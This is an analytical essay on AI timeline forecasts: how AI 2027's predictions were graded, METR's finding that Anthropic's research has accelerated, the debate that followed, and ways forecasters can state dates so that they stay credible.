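Forecasters who publish a detailed story can check whether events are keeping up with it. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that measurable quantities were progressing at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised the figure to 75%. They judged most of the descriptive predictions to be on schedule. Much as the story predicted, AI agents could book a trip but few people used them, and coding agents were changing programmers' work.

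AI 2027's specific predictions had mixed results. OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. But AI 2027 also predicted that the best AI's score on a standard programming test would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, and the actual score was 74.5%.

Grouping the predictions by category put progress at 58–66% of the predicted pace, while counting each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The graders had also written the story, yet they chose the lower figures for their headline. At 65% of the predicted pace, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the graders put it between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

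The later grade of 70–90%, from AI Futures Project's August 2026 update, is not strictly comparable with the earlier one because the group had dropped some old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. The update also listed as a miss the story's prediction that China would merge its AI projects into a single national effort by mid-2026, which did not seem to have happened. The group was less sure how to grade security. It thought Anthropic and OpenAI were probably less secure than the story's leading American company, because they were not yet secure against AI agents, but that they might look better if only the protection of their models counted.

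Under the same update, all the forecasts from August onward assumed that AI would develop as fast as was technically feasible. Before then, some of the forecasters had been predicting what would actually happen, and others what would happen if nobody slowed AI down. The shared assumption makes the forecasts clearer, but they would not apply if a government slowed AI down. The group stated this condition before the predicted date, whereas many forecasters mention one only after their prediction has failed.

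### "Effectively proven wrong"

Some officials dismissed forecasts of imminent AGI before 2027 arrived. In August 2025, two days after GPT-5 came out, President Trump's AI adviser David Sacks wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". He argued that they had assumed one company's AI would improve itself and leave everyone else behind, whereas several companies had models of similar ability. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI harmful and "effectively proven wrong".

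Sacks had a reasonable point about the companies, since a close race is some evidence against a runaway leader. But the scenario put the runaway phase in 2027, so the absence of one in 2025 could not refute the scenario. Krishnan's claim was weaker still, because forecasters who gave AGI a small chance of arriving by August 2025 had very little to retract when it didn't arrive.

That December, MIT Technology Review published *The AI doomers feel undeterred*, for which the journalist Garrison Lovely interviewed prominent people who worry about AI. Some had moved their dates a little later but were no less concerned. The computer scientist Stuart Russell compared the danger to an asteroid due to hit the earth in a few decades, and said nobody would wait until the year before to act. Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, worried that people would accuse the whole field of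 crying wolf if some colleagues' very early dates proved wrong.

By the standard set out earlier, people who expected AGI in the 2030s had suffered no failure, even though their reaction resembles that of believers who refuse to give up after a failed prophecy. Russell's answer is sound but incomplete, because it assumes that the asteroid is there. A later date doesn't make a danger less serious or add evidence that it exists.

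### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published the evidence that brought the dates forward again. From August to October 2026, its staff examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, using about 15 interviews and internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models.

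In METR's central measurement, the scores of Anthropic's models on an index combining many tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

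The estimate is very uncertain. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. The tests are mostly tasks with clear answers, which may not represent messier work. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors.

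Most news reports carried only the main result. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story, summarised it as development about twice as fast as a year earlier.

### Back to 2027

Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all said they now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slowed AI down by much. They now define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones, even if the humans were the best in the world.

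They took METR's figures to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. (Four-fifths of a doubling on a logarithmic scale is 2^0.8, or about 1.74.) That put the speed-up five months ahead of the original scenario, although in the August grading it had lagged well behind most of the other measures.

They then estimated the date in several ways:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
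|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only simulated futures that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", or skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the trend in how much speed-up each point on the test index brings | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI carries out | Late 2027 |
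| Extending employees' own reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |

Nearly all of these methods rely on METR's report or on Anthropic's figures about itself, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. An error in those sources would shift most of the dates in the same direction. METR's lower estimate of 1.4 would give an AI speed-up of only about 1.3 (1.4^0.8).

The forecasters had also been badly surprised. Three months earlier, the chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November was less than 4% even in their most aggressive model. Suppose an investigation like METR's would report such a speed-up 80% of the time if it was real and 10% of the time if it was not. Someone who started at 4% should then become only 25% confident that the speed-up was real. Anyone more confident than that must think METR's methods are more reliable than in this example, or that the 4% was much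 too low. The forecasters took the model's failure seriously and listed possible reasons for it, but reached no firm conclusion.

They published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and they warned that the modelling might contain mistakes. Their full title says the intelligence explosion looks like it will happen "in 2027 After All". The title again named a single year, although the text gave some of the most important outcomes about even odds.

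### Reactions to the return

The report and the new forecast changed many minds within two weeks. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's findings had moved many people towards earlier dates. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) The safety researcher Paul Christiano warned that AI might take over within six to twelve months, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel came to expect superintelligence by 2030. Christiano's warning put a date on the danger itself, though he presented it as a possibility. By 19 November, the magazine Defense One was running Croxton's (2026) *'I was seriously wrong'*, a story about experts who thought superintelligence could arrive the following year.

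Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, was more restrained than the forecasters. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below half. He thought that some people were treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome when it was only a serious possibility, and that others were making revisions they should have made months before. He advised against any plan whose success depends on whether the crucial events come in 2027.

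The most detailed dissent came from Tadepalli (2026), who had at first largely endorsed METR's findings. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli argues that the report concerns only the automation of AI research. People who expect superintelligence to take decades usually think that progress will stall once AI research is automated, for instance because AI will lack data on other kinds of work, and nothing METR found should change their minds.

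He also doubts that AI caused most of the acceleration. Anthropic's researchers probably had much more computing power for experiments, since a company has good reason to give its researchers more as they become more productive. If that computing power grew at twice its usual rate, then under one of Greenblatt's models, progress would be 1.24 times as fast without any extra help from AI. He inferred the increase in computing power from what a sensible company would do, and had no figures for what Anthropic did.

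Tadepalli's other main objection is to the claim that AI makes individual researchers many times faster. Anthropic staff had reported speed-ups as high as 12 times in informal polls. He calculates that even a sevenfold speed-up would mean Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI models, and he doubts its researchers would agree. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their colleagues to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2, which implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times. This understates AI's total contribution because the comparison is with an older AI system rather than with no AI.

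With speed-ups that small, Greenblatt's model gives an overall acceleration from AI of about 1.1 times. Multiplying that by the 1.24 for computing power gives roughly 1.4, which matches METR's lower estimate but leaves much of the 1.9 unexplained. His objections give good reason to doubt the 80%, but less reason to doubt that Anthropic has sped up.

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) doubts that superintelligence is imminent, but says the best sceptical arguments concern the speed and scale of change, not its direction. He also thinks people who forecast early dates have a better record than many of their critics. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July 2025.

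Todd (2026) reached a similar verdict in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, after comparing forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. The heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic, and someone who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have forecast well.

Almost any missed forecast can be defended as "directionally correct" if nobody says how slow progress must be for the forecast to count as wrong. The defence is fair here for capabilities, since people who reject the forecasters' theory can also see the improvement in test scores and finished tasks. But that improvement is much weaker evidence about catastrophe, because every AI forecaster scored so far could be right about what machines can do and wrong about whether they would escape control.

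### Effects so far

Little evidence suggests that a year of postponed dates reduced the movement's access to officials. AI Futures Project recorded that Kokotajlo testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026, after most of the postponements. One invitation is weak evidence, however, and senators may have invited him because he is famous.

California passed a law in September 2025 that requires large AI developers to publish safety plans, and New York's governor signed a similar bill in December. But that same month, President Trump ordered his administration to challenge state AI laws. Sacks supported the order, but he had opposed such laws well before GPT-5, so the later dates probably helped him argue for his position more than they led him to it.

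*AI 2027* predicted that AI would become a more important issue to the public, but the survey its forecasters chose to check this had shown no progress by August 2026. They called this their biggest error, though they thought AI had become much more prominent in other ways. The survey doesn't measure whether people trusted the forecasters less.

Donations and memberships are harder to track. Tax returns recorded the fall in Family Radio's donations, but American charities do not have to file their 2026 returns until 2027. Even then, annual totals could not separate the effects of the later forecast dates of early 2026 from those of the move back to 2027, because both fall in the same financial year.

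In July 2026, AI Futures Project published a second scenario with a year in its title, *AI 2040: Plan A*. It describes how governments could delay superintelligence until 2040, and the group calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if governments had not acted. People who read only the titles may think the group postponed its date by 13 years.

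### The first dates due

Anthropic's forecast will reach its deadline before *AI 2027* does. In March 2025 the company told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", able to match Nobel Prize winners in most fields, by late 2026 or early 2027. Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written before METR's report, expected events to have clearly falsified this forecast by the middle of 2027. He also found it unclear how likely Anthropic thought the forecast was to come true, because some of its statements sounded more confident than others.

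Greenblatt pointed out that outsiders may be slow to learn whether such a forecast has come true if a company keeps its best systems to itself. The same applies to a superhuman AI researcher, which would work inside a company, and Anthropic has already withheld much of the evidence on how close one is. If none has appeared in public by the end of 2027, the forecasters will have been wrong about something they called likely, unless governments or companies have slowed AI down or one exists in secret. The forecasters have not given a date for catastrophe, so this would not count as missing one.

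## Ways to state an AI timeline and what each risks

People who publish an early date for AI usually hope it will make others act sooner. An early date attracts attention, but there is little evidence that it changes what the public wants governments to do.

### What a near date gains

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested the effect of forecast dates in an experiment summarised in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). In March 2024 they surveyed 2,440 American adults, randomly assigned to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" to threaten jobs by 2026, 2030 or 2060, in professions ranging from software engineering to nursing. The fourth group received no date. All participants then estimated when machines would take over their own job and other people's, rated their worry about losing work, and gave their views on policies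 such as retraining, limits on automation and a universal basic income.

Nearer dates generally did not make people more worried or more supportive of the policies. Menon and Zhang found that the three groups that had read a date were, when combined, more worried about unemployment than the group that had not, but no more supportive of the policies. Only the 2060 forecast clearly raised worry about job loss on its own, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). The researchers suggest that people found a distant date more believable, but with about 610 people in each group, the 2060 result may also have been chance.

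The experiment measured fear of losing a job, not fear of catastrophe. Participants read one short text, and Menon and Zhang did not test whether participants trusted the experts in it. Officials, donors and researchers may also respond to a date differently from the general public. Still, the experiment provides no evidence that choosing an early year will win public support for regulation.

Messages about extinction may move the public even less. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, 2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children were the strongest. They did not vary the date. They suggest that *AI 2027* feels unrealistic to many readers because people underestimate exponential growth. *The Day After*, a film about nuclear war, did move the public in 1983,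 but they argue that many of its viewers still remembered bombed cities from the Second World War, and nobody has a comparable memory of AI.

Bold forecasts seem to get more attention. Rode and Fischbeck (2021), in *Apocalypse now?*, reviewed forecasts of climate catastrophe and found that those mentioning uncertainty had a smaller presence online. Scientists mentioned uncertainty far more often than other people, so the media may be biased against uncertainty rather than against science. Fame could also explain part of the pattern, because politicians and celebrities get coverage whatever they say.

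*AI 2027* got more attention than Lifland had expected, somewhere near his 90th percentile. He told AXRP that the name made more readers focus on the year than he had expected. He thought many of them had rightly learned that powerful AI could come quickly, but some were annoyed that 2027 was not the writers' median estimate. He was also disappointed that so few people wrote good alternative scenarios, since prompting them had been one of the project's aims.

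### Whether early dates cost credibility

Some people who take the danger seriously worried about early dates well before *AI 2027*. In 2023 hundreds of AI scientists and executives signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. One fear at the time was that the public would hear "soon", then see five years of useful products and no catastrophe. By 2028 the warnings would look silly, perhaps just as the danger was becoming real, and politicians who had spoken up would be reluctant to speak up again.

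AI progress after a missed date could help or hurt the people who gave the warning. The usual argument is that AI will keep improving visibly, so nobody will think the subject was a fad, and progress since 2023 supports this. But impressive products that cause no disaster could also persuade people that AI is safe. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether smaller accidents happen along the way.

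Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models, thinks early dates for AGI have already done harm. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he argues that people who wanted to slow AI down gave its makers free publicity and helped convince the White House that the technology was vital to the nation. He also fears that, after false alarms, people won't believe the warnings when AGI does arrive.

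It is hard to tell how much of this the warnings caused. The heads of the AI companies were themselves predicting AGI within five years, and their products were selling. Marcus also thought that dates two or three years away were far too early, and METR's findings at Anthropic have since weakened that part of the case. His point about incentives doesn't depend on it, because a correct warning that AI will soon be decisive could start a race just as easily as a false one.

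The same worry once led people to keep short timelines secret. A commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, recalls a private talk in 2018 where the hosts took short timelines seriously but asked the audience to keep this confidential. The hosts, who were close to Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, feared that others would conclude AI was important to get into rather than dangerous. Secrecy may have avoided some of the harm Marcus describes, but it also kept outsiders from planning for an early date or pointing out a mistake in the forecast.

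The post's author, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for more than two decades, attacked the title *AI 2027* in the same discussion for "sacrificing credibility come 2027" to look prophetic. Kokotajlo answered that the group had interviewed Yudkowsky early in the project and would probably have chosen another title if he had objected. Another commenter thought the year hardly mattered, because nobody would hold the title against the writers if AI was clearly transforming the world by the end of 2027, and "AI 2029" would not have spared them criticism if it wasn't.

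Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, made the best case for publishing short AI timelines. He argued that people who sincerely hold them should say so loudly, so that others can treat the problem with the right urgency and the forecasters can be corrected if they are wrong. A warning that AI is coming "soon" is too vague to test.

That is a strong argument for publishing the forecast, but a weaker one for the title. *AI 2027* explained in its first footnote, quoted in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, that the writers' medians were later than 2027. Including that footnote mattered more for honesty than putting the year in the title, but far more people saw the title.

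Yudkowsky prefers to say "I don't know" rather than give a number that is probably wrong. A critic in the discussion replied that he had implied dates anyway. In December 2022, Yudkowsky had tweeted that parents conceiving then "may have a fair chance" of seeing their child reach kindergarten. The critic calculated that such a child would start in September 2028 and treated this as a median date for everyone's death. "A fair chance" is vague, so the reading may be unfair. But when someone well known for warning of catastrophe gives no forecast, people will infer one from jokes and asides.

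### Deadlines in climate politics

Climate campaigners have used dates for longer than AI campaigners, and they often set deadlines for action instead of predicting when a disaster will happen. In October 2018 the IPCC reported that warming was likely to reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052, 12 to 34 years away, if it continued at the current rate. Headlines described the 12 years as the time left to avoid catastrophe, so the early end of a range became a deadline, much as the most likely year in *AI 2027* did.

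*Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) explains how scientists and campaigners turned "dangerous" warming into a deadline. Governments first agreed on a temperature limit. Scientists then found that peak warming rises almost in proportion to total carbon dioxide emissions, which let them convert the limit into a carbon budget, the amount people could still emit. Dividing the budget by yearly emissions gives the time remaining. If 420 billion tonnes are left and the world emits 42 billion a year, the budget lasts ten years, or twenty if emissions halve.

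A deadline like this changes with policy, and Asayama and colleagues worry that governments will extend it instead of meeting it. A government could let temperatures pass the limit and promise to bring them down later. Or it could reflect sunlight away from the earth, which would cool it quickly without cutting emissions. The researchers call this borrowing time, because later governments would have to remove the carbon or keep up the cooling indefinitely.

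They also warn that talk of an emergency can justify authoritarian measures, and that people will turn cynical when the world does not end at the deadline, but they offer no measurements of either effect. They accept that the 12-year figure helped to spread urgency through school strikes and declarations of a climate emergency. This effect is uncertain too, because Greta Thunberg began her strike two months before the IPCC's report.

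Wagner and Samaras, in *Do We Really Have Only 12 Years to Avoid Climate Disaster?*, call the 2030 deadline both wrong and right. No disaster is due to begin that year, but in the IPCC's scenarios for holding warming to 1.5°C, emissions had to fall by about 45% from their 2010 level by then, so it was a sensible date for checking progress.

Another climate deadline expired in 2020. In June 2017, seven prominent figures wrote in *Nature* that the Paris temperature goals would become "almost unattainable" if emissions kept rising, or even stayed level, after 2020. Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020) asked what should happen now that the three years were up. Emissions fell in 2020 because of the pandemic but soon recovered.

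When a deadline for action passes, the people who set it have to say either that it is too late or that it wasn't the last chance. The first answer discourages further effort, and the second makes the next deadline less believable. Someone who says governments must sign an AI treaty before 2027 risks facing the same choice, even if they predicted no catastrophe for that year. It is safer to say how much harder or riskier each year of delay makes the task.

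### One forecast in five forms

The choice of wording is easier to judge with a single example. Suppose that at the start of 2027 a forecaster gives these chances for an AI that can do the whole job of the best AI researcher:

| By the end of | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 | 2032 | 2035 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that it exists | 6% | 20% | 35% | 45% | 53% | 60% | 73% | 83% |

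The most likely year is 2029 and the median falls in 2031. The forecaster also thinks that, with today's safety methods, such an AI would have a 15% chance of leading to a catastrophe within five years. The same person could warn the public in any of these ways:

| Form | What the forecaster says | If the AI arrives in 2034 | If it arrives in 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single year | "AI will match the best AI researchers in 2029" | Wrong, and everyone can see it | Looks prophetic, but people who planned for 2029 are not ready |
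| Full spread | The figures above | Within the 40% given to dates after 2032 | Within the 20% given to dates before 2029 |
| Conditional | "55% by the end of 2030 if governments leave AI alone, 15% if they cap the computing power used to train it" | A mild miss without a cap, unsurprising with one | Early in either case, and very surprising with a cap |
| Capability | "Once AI can do this job, today's safety methods leave a 15% chance of catastrophe within five years" | The warning still applies | It applies at once, if anyone outside knows |
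| Undated outcome | "AI built with today's methods could end in catastrophe" | Nothing to correct | Nothing to correct, but nobody had a reason to hurry |

**A single year** is easy to remember and check, but listeners may hear more certainty than the forecaster has. Suppose a forecaster sees a 45% chance that the AI will arrive by the end of 2030 but says "2029", which listeners take to mean 90%. Suppose, too, that they start out trusting the forecaster as much as a sceptic who says 10%. If the AI has arrived by then, their confidence in the forecaster rises from 50% to 90%. If it hasn't, their confidence falls to 10%. Had they heard 45%, it would have risen to 82% or fallen to 38%. Saying "2029" therefore gains the forecaster 8 points of trust if the AI arrives and loses 28 if it doesn't.

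**A full spread** is accurate and makes later revisions easy to check, but few people will repeat eight numbers. Journalists will pick one, and they may pick badly if the forecaster hasn't chosen a headline figure. AI Futures Project admitted it was partly to blame for the press confusing modes with medians, because it had not shown its old medians very prominently. A spread can also make people complacent about an early arrival, since they may take a 20% chance by the end of 2028 to mean "no" even though it justifies a good deal of preparation. The forecaster should therefore say what actions the early chances justify.

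**A conditional claim** lets forecasters show governments that their choices matter and state the condition before anyone needs it as an excuse. It works only if it gives a probability for each branch and outsiders can check which branch happened. "If nobody slows AI down" is too vague to check, but a legal cap on computing power is easy to verify. The two figures in the example must also match the overall forecast. They do if the chance of no cap is 75%, since 0.75 × 55% + 0.25 × 15% = 45%.

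In a conditional forecast, the forecaster also needs to say whether 15% is the chance if governments capped computing power today, or the chance in whatever future turns out to have a cap. The two figures could be quite different, because the second reflects what led to the cap as well as the cap's effect. Governments are more likely to impose a cap after an alarming breakthrough, so a cap could be a sign that the AI is close.

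**A warning tied to a capability** applies whenever the AI arrives, so it is the most useful form if the forecaster is unsure of the date. Its main weakness is that the trigger may come too soon before the danger for anyone to act. Lifland told AXRP that his median for the time from an automated coder to superintelligence was about two years, though he gave a one-in-five chance to more than ten. If a new law takes two years to pass and enforce, a government that waits for the automated coder would be too late about half the time on his figures. It would need an earlier trigger, or a law passed in advance that takes effect at the trigger.

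A threshold can also be set too low, which causes a false alarm just as a date set too early does. In 2023 some groups wanted strict controls on AI trained with more than about 10^23 arithmetic operations, a level that publicly available models had already passed without disaster. As with the forecasts for 2027, a company could also reach the capability in private, so this form of timeline depends on inspection or a duty to report.

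**An undated claim** about the outcome suits someone who thinks they know where AI leads but not how fast. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, but they decline to say when. This is consistent, just as a doctor may know that an untreated disease is fatal without knowing whether the patient has two years or ten.

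Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who run a company that aims to automate work, called their reply to the book "Unfalsifiable stories of doom". The book's claim could be proved false if somebody built superintelligence by these methods and people survived, but that test comes only after the step that Yudkowsky and Soares ask the world not to take. Until then, years without a catastrophe are almost no evidence of whether they are right. They could answer much of the objection by listing what they expect to see in weaker systems and which results would make them less sure. The example forecaster has a different problem with this form, because "could end in catastrophe" is compatible with a probability of 1% or 90%, so listeners cannot tell how worried to be.

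### Betting on the end of the world

A forecaster who makes a bet has to be definite. In 2017 Yudkowsky bet the economist Bryan Caplan that AI would kill everyone by 1 January 2030, at what people in the LessWrong discussion call even odds. Because Yudkowsky couldn't collect if he won, Caplan paid him $100 up front, and Yudkowsky promised to return $200, adjusted for inflation, if the world was still there on that date.

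This bet is also a loan, which makes it much weaker evidence of belief than it looks. Doubling money in 13 years takes a return of about 5.5% a year above inflation, so someone who could earn that elsewhere would break even on Yudkowsky's side even if they gave doom no chance. If the best available return were 2%, the $100 would grow to about $129. Taking the bet would then make sense only for someone who put the chance of doom above 35%, since a 65% chance of paying $200 has an expected cost of $130. The economists who studied Harold Camping's followers needed a comparison group for the same reason.

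The stakes were small too, and Yudkowsky was partly joking. He said he hoped to use Caplan's record of winning bets to keep the world safe until 2030. Even a serious bet at even odds would settle little, because one deadline passing without a catastrophe is a weak test of such a forecast, as it was of Allison's 51% estimate.

Bets on steps that should come before a catastrophe are more useful than bets on the catastrophe itself, because both sides will be alive to settle them. Forecasters could bet on the year when independent testers first confirm that an AI can run a research project unaided, or on how fast test scores rise. But the terms must match the theory behind the forecast. A bet on test scores, like Ehrlich's wager on metal prices, could have a clear winner and still reveal little about the danger.

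### Policies that hold up if the date is wrong

Some measures are worth starting now under almost any reasonable AI arrival date, because they take years to build and cost little to maintain. If an inspection system for AI companies takes three years to set up and work starts at the beginning of 2027, it will be ready by the end of 2029. Under the example forecast, there is a 35% chance that the AI arrives before the system is ready. Starting two years later raises that chance to 53%.

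Now suppose every date in the forecast should be three years later. Starting at once leaves no chance that the AI arrives before the system is ready, while waiting two years leaves a 20% chance. That increase is slightly larger than under the original dates, so a three-year error makes almost no difference to the case for starting. If the dates were ten years too early, waiting would do no harm, but starting too soon would only mean running the system for some extra years.

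If governments halted AI development in 2028 and 2029, but the AI they were worried about was not due until 2034, they would have spent most of their political support before they needed it. They might also find a second halt harder to justify. Governments need better evidence of timing for measures that are more burdensome for each year they last.

Funders face the same choice. Yudkowsky complained in his post that Open Philanthropy had relied on dates that were too late, such as the median of about 2050 in a 2020 report by its researcher Ajeya Cotra. A researcher it had funded replied, in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, that people there mostly acted on shorter timelines because those were the futures they could most easily influence. He advised looking for actions that don't depend on the date, but added that this can mean giving up a lot of value, in which case people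 have to act on their best forecast.

Policies that don't depend on a date can also attract people who disagree about timelines. Marcus rejected forecasts of two or three years, yet he wants society to work much harder on AI safety. He says that even 10 or 20 years is "not a lot". A campaign that depends entirely on 2027 gives someone like him a reason to stay away.

### What to publish beforehand

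A forecaster should publish the full probability distribution, including the probability of "never", and label the mode and median so that others can check later revisions. Forecasters who disagree should each give their own figures. The AI Futures Project did this, but after newspapers confused Lifland's numbers with Kokotajlo's, it changed its web page to show the better-known Kokotajlo's numbers first. Rode and Fischbeck suggest that scientists who try to appear unanimous may make a catastrophe sound more serious but damage their credibility.

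The forecaster should define the event precisely enough that an opponent could judge whether it has happened. If the evidence is inside a company, the forecaster should also name who will decide. The probability of catastrophe should be given separately, so that nobody can treat the date predicted for a capability as a prediction of when the world will end.

Publishing the next revision in advance also helps. In the example, the forecast gives a 20% chance that the AI arrives by the end of 2028. If it hasn't arrived by then, the median should move from 2031 to the end of 2032, when the original forecast reaches 60% (the first 20 points plus half of the remaining 80). The chance of arrival by the end of 2030 should fall from 45% to 31%, because only 25 of the remaining 80 points lie before then. A forecaster who has already published these figures can make the change without looking evasive.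 If the median moves to 2036 instead, readers know that something besides the passage of time must explain it, and they can ask what.

Forecasters can treat early signs in the same way. Suppose this one considers whether an outside body will find, by the end of 2027, that AI has doubled the pace of research. The forecaster puts the chance of that finding at 60% if the AI is coming by 2030 and 20% if it isn't. If the body does find this, the forecaster's 45% chance of the AI coming by 2030 should rise to 71%. If it looks and doesn't find it, the 45% should fall to 29%. Writing down both numbers prevents the forecaster from counting the finding as strong evidence when it appears and dismissing its absence.

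Updating on a regular schedule makes it harder for forecasters to revise only when it suits them. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* commits its writers to regular updates, and the group introduced its April 2026 revision with "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" Forecasters should also keep their old forecasts online, with grades. In Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Kokotajlo grades a 2021 essay in which he predicted the next five years, which he can do only because he described each year in detail. A grade from someone who disagrees with him would be more useful than his own.

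Some people cannot publish what they believe because of an employer's rules or a fear of starting a race. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post wished that such people would publish hashes. A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a document, and changing even one letter of the document produces a different string. A researcher can post the string today and the document in 2030, and anyone can then confirm that the text has not changed. Nobody can read the forecast until then, so it cannot serve as a warning. Someone could also post hashes of ten conflicting forecasts and later reveal only the one that came true, so readers should insist on seeing all of them.
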